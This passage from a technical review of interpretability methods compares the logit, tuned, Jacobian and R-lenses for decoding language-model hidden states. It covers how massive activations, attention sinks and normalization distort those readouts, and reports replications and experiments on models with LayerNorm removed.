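*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* concludes that models begin with statistical guesses and refine them later. However, a tuned lens would produce the same pattern from a state with no information. When the state does not help predict the model's output, the lens minimizes its training loss by always giving the model's average output, in which the top word is a common one. It can do this with its learned offset alone.

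The paper tests for such an artifact in two ways. First, it compares average probabilities and finds that the tuned lens gives common tokens about the right probability, but the lens is trained to produce that match. Second, it reduces the weight of "the" in the training loss by a factor of 1,000 and finds that "the" is still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers. This is better evidence, but other common words kept their full weight. If the unembedding matrix has a direction that raises all common words together, as it does in Llama 2 13B, training on those words could also make the lens raise "the". Giving the lens the average state of a layer, which contains nothing specific to a prompt, would show how much of the tendency to predict common words comes from the lens itself.

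An experiment on the running model gives more support to the tuned lens's readouts at later layers. The experiment copied a hidden state from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice exam question at the same layer. When the state was copied at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but when it was copied at a later layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative". The tuned lens predicted the layer at which the answers changed well in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B. It did not in Llama 3 8B, partly because the lens's top guesses included words such as "neutral", which was not an option.

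### Whether the lens gives the answer too early

A tuned lens is a linear map trained to predict the model's final output from a hidden state. It can therefore learn that states about one topic tend to lead to a certain answer, and output that answer before the model has computed it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* raises this objection and reports that the tuned lens tends to skip intermediate steps that the model does not write out.

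However, the tuned lens's readouts sometimes differ from the final output and can be more accurate. Belrose and colleagues gave models examples with wrong labels and measured the accuracy of their answers at each layer. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the end. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports a similar result on newer models, including Qwen 3.5 9B. The models were given sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process for which the correct next-token probabilities are known exactly. The tuned lens was not trained on those probabilities, yet its readouts from early and middle layers were closer to them than the model's output was.

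Both results concern possible answers to the question the model is about to answer. A tuned lens may miss an intermediate concept that the model never writes down, because the training loss does little to reward revealing it. This affects studies such as *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), which trained tuned lenses for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B with the original recipe and used them to look for the unstated middle step of two-step questions. If that step ranks low, the model may not have represented it, or the lens may have failed to reveal it.

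### Evaluations on newer models

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026) still refers to BLOOM and OPT when it explains the logit lens's failures. On newer models, the gap between the two lenses is often small, but most comparisons test something other than the decoded words.

Liu and colleagues used classifiers to predict from a lens's output whether an answer is correct. They compared the two lenses on Llama 3 8B and two Llama 2 models, with two sets of questions and two measures of performance. The logit lens scored higher in all 12 comparisons, but never by more than 0.03. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tuned lens's learned map adds no useful information for this task.

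Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, looked for attention heads that retrieve an answer from a long text. They scored each head by how strongly its output points toward the answer's row in the unembedding matrix. This could favor late layers, whose outputs are already in the same coordinates as the unembedding matrix. In Gemma 3 27B, the highest-scoring heads remained in the late layers after a tuned lens correction, so drift in coordinates across layers does not seem to explain that result. Krojer and colleagues found that the tuned lens brought little or no improvement on visual tokens.

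*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares the logit lens with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into another prompt and lets the model decode it. The paper uses both methods to check whether a model had already settled on the correct answer at each of 8,864 reasoning steps. At middle layers, the two methods agreed on 75.6% of the steps. In nearly all the other cases, Patchscopes detected the correct answer and the logit lens did not. On this task, a positive reading from the logit lens was therefore more trustworthy than a negative one.

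None of these comparisons scores attention sinks separately, and an average over long texts would hide a failure on them. If a lens's loss were 10 bits higher on the first token of every 2,048, its perplexity would rise by only about 0.3%. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) leaves out the first 16 positions of each sequence when fitting a Jacobian lens. This keeps most sinks at the start of a text from influencing the fit, but does not test how well the lens reads them.

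### Outliers or drift

Belrose and colleagues offer both outlier dimensions and drift as reasons for the logit lens's failures. Their main evidence comes from the *covariance matrix* of the hidden states at each layer, which records how much every coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. They compared the matrices $C$ and $C'$ of two layers with

$$\frac{\langle C, C'\rangle_F}{\|C\|_F\,\|C'\|_F}$$

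Drift between two layers can be measured by the cosine similarity of their hidden-state covariance matrices, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two outlier dimensions that dominate this comparison. With those dimensions removed, the similarity falls smoothly as the distance between layers grows, so the drift is not just a side effect of the outliers. The covariance also often changes sharply at the final layer, which may be why keeping the last layer helps.

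The two dimensions may dominate the similarity measure without affecting many tokens. Suppose a coordinate has the value 500 at one token in 2,048 and is near zero elsewhere. Its variance is about 122, and because the measure in effect squares variances, it contributes about 14,900. If each of the other 5,119 coordinates has a variance of 1, together they contribute about 5,100. A massive activation at the first token of each chunk could therefore dominate the comparison, even though a logit lens would read nearly all the remaining tokens normally.

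Belrose and colleagues also applied each layer's tuned lens to the states of other layers and measured the increase in loss, which they call the *transfer penalty*. The penalty was small between neighboring layers, and its rank correlation with covariance similarity was −0.78. These results are consistent with gradual drift, but distant layers differ in many ways, so the correlation does not show that differences in covariance cause the penalty.

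When Belrose and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Pythia 6.9B, only removing the first layer seriously harmed the model. Neighboring layers must therefore encode information in similar ways.

The transfer penalty was higher for lenses trained on layers with the two outlier dimensions and tested on layers without them than for the reverse. These lenses may have learned to compensate for large values and continued to do so where there were none. But in Pythia 12B the layers without outliers are also the earliest, and a lens from a late layer may fail on an early state because the state does not yet contain the information the lens uses. This second explanation is more likely if the outliers occur only at first tokens, because so few tokens could hardly affect the average loss.

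The evidence suggests that drift and missing constants cause most of the logit lens's errors at ordinary tokens. Massive activations affect too few positions to explain the bias in GPT-Neo, and the repeated input tokens in BLOOM and OPT-125M don't look like an effect of extreme values. The share of errors due to ordinary outlier dimensions is uncertain, since the tuned lens's offset and matrix can both correct for them. Extreme values could still be the main problem at attention sinks, but these comparisons provide almost no evidence about those tokens.

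Belrose and colleagues report results only for the complete tuned lens, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the offset alone. An experiment to separate the causes could compare five readouts of the same states:

1. The ordinary logit lens.
2. A logit lens that first sets the known extreme coordinates, in a copy of the state, to their average values in the last layer.
3. A lens with only a learned offset.
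4. A lens with an offset and a separate multiplier for each coordinate.
5. The full tuned lens.

If the second readout closed most of the gap between the first and the fifth, extreme coordinates would be the main cause of the gap. If only the fifth did, the cause would be drift that mixes coordinates. An improvement from the offset alone would suggest a missing constant, which could include outliers. The experiment would need a control that changes the same number of ordinary coordinates, and separate scores for sink tokens. The version of GPT-2 that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm would provide another check. Its first token has a moderate norm and its output step does not divide by the state's length, so any advantage the tuned lens still had there could not come from flattening.

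## Tests of the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens needs no training, whereas training can make the tuned lens show an answer too early. Gurnee and colleagues calculate the Jacobian lens's matrix from the network's derivatives. On several models, it is better than the logit lens at revealing intermediate steps that the model does not write out. But it ends with the same normalization and unembedding matrix as the logit lens, and nothing in its construction specifically removes a massive activation.

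### Building the lens from derivatives

Suppose someone slightly changes the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final state at position $t$ and at later positions $t'$. For a small change, the shift equals the change multiplied by a matrix of derivatives, the *Jacobian*. The lens uses its average over positions and prompts:

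$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The Jacobian lens computes $W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$, which is the logit lens when $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. For one block that computes $h + F(h)$, the derivative at the same position is $I + \partial F/\partial h$. The logit lens keeps only the $I$, which passes the state through unchanged, while the Jacobian lens also includes the average response of the later blocks.

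Gurnee and colleagues average over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, but ten sequences were enough to beat both older lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their default lens for this model stops at the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts.

Early positions have extra weight in the average because they have more later positions to affect. In a 128-token sequence, the first 16 positions are 12.5% of all positions but account for 23% of the pairs $(t, t')$.

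### Comparisons on Claude

In Sonnet 4.5, how much the logit lens and the J-lens agree depends on depth. The table compares them, with the cosine taken between the vectors that the two lenses assign to the same vocabulary token.

| Depth | Cosine | Readouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Near 0 | Neither lens gives meaningful words |
| 38–58% | Rises to about 0.7 | The J-lens shows intermediate steps that the logit lens mostly misses |
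| 62–92% | High | The logit lens begins to show the same steps |
| Last few layers | Near 1 | Both show the predicted next token |

The correct answer to one prompt is the color of the fourth planet from the Sun. The J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red", but below 58% depth it shows fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% depth onward, and "Mars" appears lower in the list, if at all.

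Gurnee and colleagues repeated the comparison on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They scored each lens by how often that word was among its top $k$ tokens at any layer, combined over many values of $k$. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets, and the tuned lens came last. The J-lens's lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and word associations, and larger for translation, arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words.

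On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate word also changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the matching logit-lens or tuned-lens direction, as measured by KL divergence.

For predicting the next token, the order reverses. The tuned lens matches the model's output best at every depth, and through most of the network the J-lens does worse than even the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a feature, since they did not build the lens to anticipate the output. There is also an algebraic reason. With $\mu_\ell$ and $\mu_L$ for the average states at the two layers, a linear approximation of the final state is

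$$h_L \approx J_\ell h_\ell + (\mu_L - J_\ell\,\mu_\ell)$$

The lens leaves out the part in parentheses, so it lacks constants that the later layers add to every state. A tuned lens can learn these constants as its offset.

In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity, and without the offset its readouts are almost the same as the logit lens's. The offset is the same for every input, so the tuned lens's better predictions in these layers provide no information about the particular text.

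The J-lens is also uninformative in those layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that the excess kurtosis of its logits, which is high when a few tokens stand out, was near zero there. Flattening can't be the reason, because multiplying every logit by the same factor doesn't change the kurtosis.

A second measurement suggests that the matrix itself may be at fault. In the early layers, the J-lens vectors lie mostly in a small subspace. In the extreme case of a single direction, $J = \sigma u v^\top$, and

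$$J h = \sigma\,(v\cdot h)\,u$$

If the lens matrix had rank one, $J = uv^\top$, RMSNorm would remove everything about the hidden state $h$ except the sign of $v\cdot h$, and the lens could produce only two lists of words. The measured subspace has more than one dimension, but a few dominant directions in the matrix could still distort a readout even when no coordinate of the hidden state is extreme.

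### What happens to a massive activation

As with the tuned lens, a massive activation at coordinate $j$ still shrinks the content in the final normalization unless column $j$ of the lens's matrix is very small. The algebra suggests that this column usually isn't small for the J-lens, though this is an inference, not a measurement.

Take a token in Llama 2 with a massive activation of 2,557, and suppose that a late feed-forward block adds −2,557 to cancel it. Now increase the whole state by 1%. The block's RMSNorm removes the change in length, so the block still adds −2,557, and about 26 is left over. An extra 26 at the input has become an extra 26 at the output, just as if the block were missing. In general, ignoring the tiny constant $\varepsilon$, a block that normalizes its input with RMSNorm satisfies

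$$\left(I + \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\right)h = h$$

Multiplying the Jacobian by the state at which it was computed loses the block's entire update. This result is no longer exact across several blocks, because each block's derivative is computed at a different state.

Averaging is unlikely to restore the cancellation, because nearly all positions in the average have no massive activation to cancel. The averaged Jacobian instead passes states through largely unchanged. The notes to *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of published lenses, compare how the Jacobians of an untrained and a fully trained model transform the same random directions. The cosine similarity between the two models' outputs was 0.509, and it fell to 0.008 after subtracting the part that passes straight through.

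Stopping the lens one layer before the model's last can make the problem worse. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, the last layer cancels the massive activations, so a lens that stops before it leaves out the cancellation.

A least-squares fit would treat these values very differently. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, compare the average Jacobian with the matrix that best predicts the average of the current and later final states, $y$, from the hidden state:

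$$W^* = \text{Cov}(y, h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The two are equal if hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional bell curve, but can differ otherwise. In Qwen3-8B, both this difference and the error from treating the network as linear were largest in the early layers. Yan and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the noisy readouts there.

Massive activations are far from Gaussian. Suppose a coordinate is 2,557 at one token in 128 and has a standard deviation of 0.4 elsewhere, and that later layers cancel the large value but leave the others alone. By the argument above, the average derivative is about 1. The least-squares slope is about

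$$\frac{0.16}{50{,}700} \approx 0.000003$$

The least-squares map would almost delete the coordinate, while the J-lens would keep it at full size. Deleting one coordinate out of thousands loses little content, so the least-squares map might work better than the J-lens at attention sinks. But it could skip intermediate steps, as the tuned lens does.

Flattening matters less when a method uses only the direction of the readout. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) use J-lens vectors in *U-Space* to build four directions for kinds of uncertainty, such as ambiguity and conflicting evidence. They project the hidden state onto these directions and rescale the four numbers to a fixed length, which removes any shrinkage common to all four. Each direction is also a difference between words for doubt and words for certainty, so an extreme coordinate has no effect if it affects both groups equally. If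 it affects one group more, it can still change the result's direction.

### Skipping early positions

Attention sinks can also distort the matrix during fitting. The derivative of RMSNorm is inversely proportional to the state's root mean square. Once a token has massive activations, small changes to its state therefore barely affect later blocks, and its Jacobian should be close to the identity. Before the massive activations appear, its Jacobian could be very large, because a small change to the state can greatly alter the massive activations that the next few layers create. If so, sinks would mainly harm the fit in the earliest layers.

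Published lenses differ in how they treat these positions. Gurnee and colleagues tried leaving out the first several tokens for Sonnet 4.5 and found no meaningful improvement. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of lenses for eight open models, skips the first four positions, as do the Olmo 3 lenses. *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* skips 16. In an independent replication on Qwen3.6 27B, the researchers skipped four tokens because of their high norms.

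Skipping positions when estimating the matrix improves it only for the positions that remain. If a researcher applies the lens to a skipped first token, that token's massive activation still enters the calculation, and the matrix was estimated without any states like it.

Mistakes in fitting the lens are easy to miss. The developer of the Olmo 3 lenses made four incorrect attempts, and all of them gave plausible output. One attempt used the state that enters a layer instead of the one that leaves it, and the resulting matrix still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to a published lens.

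### The failed replication on GPT-2

In September 2026, an independent replication compared the J-lens and the logit lens on GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 Medium (355 million). In checks of the code, replacing the J-lens matrix with the identity gave exactly the logit lens, and the derivatives matched direct numerical estimates.

The main test used 60 prompts to measure how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens each ranked the model's own top next token. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Medium, the Jacobian lens did better at only one of 23 layers, and the two median ranks at that layer differed by one place. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 barely changed the result for GPT-2 Small.

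Much of this agrees with the results on Sonnet 4.5, where the J-lens was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token. A second test measured the probability of the tokens one to five positions ahead. The J-lens should be suited to this, given its purpose, but it did worse by 8 to 9 nats at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small.

Flattening can't explain a gap this large. A readout that gives every token the same probability has a loss of 10.8 nats, and one based only on word frequency has a loss of roughly 7. The J-lens could do as well as the uniform readout only if the logit lens had a loss below 3 nats, which is implausible for tokens several positions ahead. The J-lens must therefore have given high probabilities to the wrong tokens.

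In this model, skipping early positions improved the J-lens's average median rank in the early layers from 8,320 with none skipped to 1,937 with 16 skipped and 408 with 32. The first improvement could come from removing the attention sink, but the second probably has another cause, because GPT-2's massive activations occur only at the starting token. Skipping more positions may help by giving nearby targets more weight, which suits a next-token test. Even the best version was far behind the logit lens, whose median ranks were between 1 and 43.

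#### An improvement from outlier dimensions

In the replication, another test kept only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries and set the rest to zero. The J-lens then beat the logit lens at seven of 11 layers, but the words it produced were useless. Only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts, and the top five contained only filler such as commas and spaces. The surviving entries traced back to two of the three outlier dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel had found in GPT-2, so selecting entries by size had kept these dimensions and discarded most of the content.

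In a separate test on GPT-2 Medium, the strongest directions in the Jacobian had about ten times the gain of the part that passes straight through. Adding a multiple of the identity, $J + \lambda I$, steadily improved agreement with the model's next token. Some improvement is expected, because a very large $\lambda$ turns the J-lens into the logit lens, which was already better. At layer 12, however, the mixture scored 0.294 and the logit lens 0.275, so the Jacobian may add some useful information, though the samples were small.

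The GPT-2 results provide little evidence about intermediate steps, since neither test looked for a concept that the model computes but doesn't output. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The small number of fitting sequences is a less convincing explanation for the results, because in Olmo 3 7B, lenses fitted on two separate samples of 25 sequences mapped the same directions to outputs with a cosine similarity of 0.987.

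### Word frequency as a confound

The filler tokens did well because a fixed list of common tokens can score well on a rank test. About a hundred words make up roughly half of ordinary English text. A readout that always lists the most common tokens first could therefore give the next token a median rank of around 100 without using the hidden state.

GPT-2's final LayerNorm bias, as Kobayashi and colleagues found, produces a list of this kind. In the GPT-2 replication, the bias's contribution to each token's logit had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of that token's frequency, measured on 300,000 tokens. Both lenses add this same contribution to every readout. Removing it changed the median ranks at layer 0 drastically:

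| Lens | With the bias | Without the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 43 | 910 |
| J-lens | 2,759 | 40,992 |

Random ordering would give a median rank of about 25,000, so the J-lens without the bias did worse than chance. Much of the logit lens's apparent success at this layer came from its tendency to rank common tokens highly. After correction for this, the J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers, so token frequency does not explain the J-lens's worse results.

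Token frequency is less likely to confound a test of intermediate words. "Mars" would rarely appear near the top of a fixed list of common tokens, and such a list could not change with the prompt. For next-token tests, it helps to compare the lens with a list ranked by frequency alone and to count how many different tokens the lens ranks first.

### Results on open models

The J-lens can work on small models. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, fitted a J-lens to Qwen3.5-0.8B with 100 sequences and tested it on the six sets of prompts from Gurnee and colleagues. A lens that always ranked the intermediate word first would score 1.

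| Prompts | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Two-step questions | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Translation | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Word association | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The J-lens's advantage is mostly in the middle layers. At the best layer, it ranked the intermediate word higher than the logit lens did in 59.5% of cases. This model has fewer than a billion parameters, so small size alone is unlikely to explain the failure on GPT-2. Differences in task and model family are both plausible explanations.

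According to the tutorial, word association and poetry are too hard for a model of this size. Massive activations could also explain the poor results. The lens is applied at a period in the word-association set and at a line break in the poetry set, and both tokens carry massive activations in several models. Word-association prompts may contain only one period, at the very end. Recording the norm at these positions would test this explanation. The J-lens did recover words at these positions in Sonnet 4.5, so punctuation is not a problem for every model.

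Yan and colleagues tried to improve the lens by averaging only over the most influential pairs of positions. They defined the *energy* of a pair as the squared size of its Jacobian and found that a small share of pairs holds most of the energy. To test the change, they counted the layer-and-position cells where the intermediate concept ranked in the top ten. On Qwen3-8B, keeping the top 20% of pairs raised the average count from 18.7 to 22.1, but results on two-step questions did not improve. Keeping only the top 1% reduced the average count to 16.5.

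Some high-energy pairs involve one position that affects many later ones. Yan and colleagues interpret such positions as important concepts if they pass a filter: they must be stable across prompts and fall on interpretable tokens. But an attention sink at the first token would also be stable across prompts. If sinks have high energy in the early layers, the filter keeps positions that other recipes skip. Applying the filter with and without those positions would show whether the pattern comes from important concepts or attention sinks.

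### Holding the denominator constant

The R-lens changes how the derivatives treat normalization. It builds on a method that Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, developed for finding the components responsible for a model's behavior. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* applies three of its rules to the J-lens:

- Treat the normalization's denominator as a constant.
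- Treat the nonlinear factor inside SiLU as a constant.
- Where a feed-forward block multiplies two paths together, give each path half of the derivative.

For a Llama-style feed-forward block without biases, these rules restore exactly what the ordinary Jacobian loses. If $D$ is the block's modified derivative at a state $h$, then

$$(I + D)\,h = h + F(h)$$

The map now includes the whole update, including the cancellation of a massive activation, but only for the token that supplied the derivative. Ordinary tokens dominate the average, and their normalization denominators may be about a hundred times smaller than a sink token's, so the averaged map could produce updates that are far too large when applied to a sink token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* notes that the R-lens also leaves the model's forward values and unembedding matrix unchanged. The readout still ends with the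 usual final normalization.

At ordinary tokens in larger models, the R-lens gives clearer early readouts than the J-lens. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens shows "Japan" at the word "sushi" from layer 2, while the J-lens shows it from layer 14. At "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranks it below 1,000. This is evidence that at least some early states contain readable information that the J-lens misses.

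The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested. Its lead tended to grow with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens directions for the intermediate words reduced accuracy on 30 two-step questions more than removing the J-lens directions did.

According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the developers chose the R-lens settings for DeepSeek-V4-Flash by comparing several variants, while the matching J-lens used the standard recipe. This difference makes the trend with size less certain. The R-lens also applies all three rules together, so we cannot tell from these results how much of the improvement comes from the constant denominator. Testing a version with only that rule, and scoring it separately at sink tokens and ordinary tokens, would measure the effect of normalization more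 directly.

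## Models trained or altered to avoid the distortion

The R-lens and the other lenses leave the model unchanged, but other researchers have changed the model itself, either by removing the division in layer normalization or by training the model so that extreme values don't form. If a logit lens became more accurate in such a model, that would be good evidence about what had distorted it before. Better readouts are expected but haven't yet been shown, because the main experiments on these models measure loss, attention and the size of activations, and don't decode hidden states layer by layer. The closest experiment tests direct logit attribution in a GPT-2 without LayerNorm.

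### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced the standard deviation that LayerNorm computes for each token with a fixed number $\bar\sigma$:

$$\text{norm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h - \mu}{\bar\sigma} + b$$

When this change was made everywhere at once, GPT-2 Small's loss became undefined or stayed far above 20, compared with 10.8 for uniform guessing. Heimersheim therefore switched off one normalization at a time and fine-tuned the model in between, starting with the inputs to the feed-forward blocks, then attention, then the final normalization. The first position and the end-of-text token, which have much larger standard deviations, kept a separate constant until near the end. The procedure took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU. The best model had a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a model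 with LayerNorm and the same fine-tuning. On the Pile, a more varied collection of text, the gap was 0.05, which Heimersheim estimates is like shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

Baroni and colleagues extended the procedure to GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. To keep training stable, they added a penalty that pulls the standard deviation at every position toward the average for ordinary tokens.

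Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, fade out all the chosen normalizations together. For RMSNorm, their layer computes

$$t\; g \odot \frac{h}{\text{RMS}(h)} + (1-t)\; c\,\tilde g \odot h$$

Here $t$ falls from 1 to 0 during training, $\tilde g$ is a second learned gain, and $c$ is a constant chosen to make the two terms match as closely as possible at the start. One version keeps the final normalization and another removes it too. The table gives the loss on web text.

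| GPT-2 model | With LayerNorm, fine-tuned | Baroni: all removed | Kanavalau: final one kept | Kanavalau: all removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

Removing normalization slightly reduces performance, and Baroni and colleagues could not eliminate this gap with longer fine-tuning. Their XL model had an average loss of 130 on the Pile because it failed badly on a few sequences. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. The fully normalization-free XL model from Kanavalau and colleagues had an average loss of 2.65 on the same collection, so this failure is avoidable.

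#### The first token and the entropy neurons

In GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, the norm of the first token's hidden state jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. Without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500 throughout the network, similar to other tokens. Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without the penalty on standard deviations, so the penalty alone can't explain it. Attention sinks mostly remained, as the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55% to 45%.

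Removing layer normalization stopped the entropy neurons from working, as expected for neurons that act through its denominator. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium before and after the removal. Replacing these neurons' activations with their averages raised the original model's loss but did not change the altered model's.

The altered models were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first gap as 0.0019, but gives its confidence interval as 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of the entropy neurons explains only part of the overconfidence.

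#### What became exact and what did not improve

Removing LayerNorm made direct logit attribution exact, as follows from the algebra. A control model with the same fine-tuning that kept LayerNorm had an error of 58%, compared with 49% in the original GPT-2 Small, so fine-tuning alone did not reduce the error.

Heimersheim had argued that the common practice of freezing the scale probably does not hide important behavior, since GPT-2 can adapt to a fixed scale. The 49% error shows that freezing can still give a wrong picture of what a component does in the original model. The division can have a large effect there even if the network can learn to work without it.

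Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate. This method uses a gradient to estimate what would happen if a researcher copied a state from one run into another, which takes much less computation than making every copy. Researchers had blamed LayerNorm for the method's errors, because the normalization's derivative is zero along the hidden state's own direction. Baroni and colleagues compared the estimates with real copies on 480 prompts about who gave an object to whom. Removing LayerNorm raised the error by an average of only 0.026 per layer, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so other nonlinear steps must cause most of it. The Jacobian lens also relies on derivatives, so removing normalization might not improve it much either. However, the lens averages derivatives over many prompts, and nobody has tested it on these models.

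### How a fixed scale would change the logit lens

With a fixed scale, the whole output step is one matrix $M$ plus a constant. The gap between the model's logits and a logit lens at layer $\ell$ is then

$$\text{logits} - \text{lens}(h_\ell) = M\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}(a_k + m_k)$$

The lens's error exactly equals the sum of what the later blocks add directly to the logits. A large coordinate can no longer shrink the others, so flattening cannot occur.

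However, redirection could get worse, because a fixed scale does not limit the size of a large coordinate. If a first token still had a norm of 3,600 and the scale suited tokens with a norm of 400, the part of its logits that depends on the hidden state would be nine times too large. The lens's readouts should improve in these GPT-2 models because the first token's norm also fell.

A fixed scale could also introduce a new distortion in the early layers. Ordinary normalization scales up early states that have small norms, but a fixed scale leaves them small. In the original GPT-2, norms grow with depth. If they still do after normalization is removed, early states will produce small logits while the final bias keeps its full size. In GPT-2 Small, that bias mostly ranks tokens by frequency, so the early rows of a lens grid could fill with common words even if no coordinate is extreme. A fair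 comparison would therefore score the lens with and without the bias.

Confidence is harder to interpret too. Kanavalau and colleagues show that, with a final normalization, training has no direct incentive to lengthen the last hidden state, because length does not affect the logits. Without it, if the correct token has probability $p$ and leads its closest rival by $m$ logits, the gradient of the loss satisfies

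$$\nabla_h \text{loss}\cdot h \;\le\; -(1-p)\,m$$

The right side is negative, so a longer state always lowers the loss. When Kanavalau and colleagues removed the final normalization in small models trained on simple stories, the logits grew rapidly unless a penalty held the state's length near a target. The probabilities from a model trained with the penalty therefore depend partly on it.

Kanavalau and colleagues list robustness to activation outliers as an open question. In their models that keep the final normalization, any remaining extreme values could still flatten a readout.

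### Giving attention heads another way to do nothing

If an attention head could contribute nothing without sending its spare attention to a sink token, the model might not need massive activations. Sun and colleagues (2024) gave each head an extra learned key $k'$ and value $v'$ that every token can attend to:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\;\, k']}{\sqrt d}\right)\begin{bmatrix} V \\ v'^\top \end{bmatrix}$$

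Sun and colleagues trained three small GPT-2 models: a standard one, one with an extra sink token at the start of each text, and one with additional learned keys and values. All three performed equally well, but only the third had no massive activations. Its largest activations grew gradually with depth. They expected its attention maps to be easier to interpret, but did not test a vocabulary readout.

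Another option is to keep the massive activations but move them to a token that nobody needs to read. Some vision transformers have extra *register* tokens alongside the image patches. In the largest such model that Sun and colleagues examined, the massive activations occurred at a single register and never at a patch. Replacing the registers with their averages left its image classification accuracy at 87.0%. A language model with a similar arrangement would confine the distortion to one column of a lens grid.

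Sun and colleagues (2026) tested several other designs at a larger scale by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design or training at a time.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
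| Fixed gate for each channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Extra normalization of block outputs | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Loss computed only from position 1,024 onward | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

An input-dependent gate multiplies the attention signal by a number computed from the current hidden state, so the model can reduce a head's output directly. Such gates, applied per channel or per head, nearly eliminated attention sinks and greatly reduced the largest activation, but a learned gate that stays the same for every input did not. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model released in 2025, uses input-dependent gates. It also differs from earlier Qwen models in other ways, so a better readout from it would not show that the gates were responsible.

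The normalization changes reduced massive activations but did not remove the attention sinks. Normalizing each block's output limits how much one block can add to the hidden state. DynamicTanh applies $\tanh(\alpha x)$ to each coordinate separately, so no coordinate affects the scale of another. If DynamicTanh also replaced the final normalization, a huge value could not flatten the logit lens readout, and it would count no more than any other value that had reached the function's limit.

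The last row of the table shows the opposite combination. When the training loss included only predictions with a long context, most sinks disappeared but the largest activation became ten times larger. An attention map without sinks therefore does not guarantee a reliable readout.

#### Reducing the gradients instead

Massive activations may partly be a by-product of training. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026), the explanation starts from how attention carries training signals backward. If later token $t$ gives sink token $s$ an attention weight $a_{ts}$, and $q_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$, the gradient at the sink's value vector is

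$$\sum_{t\ge s} a_{ts}\,q_t$$

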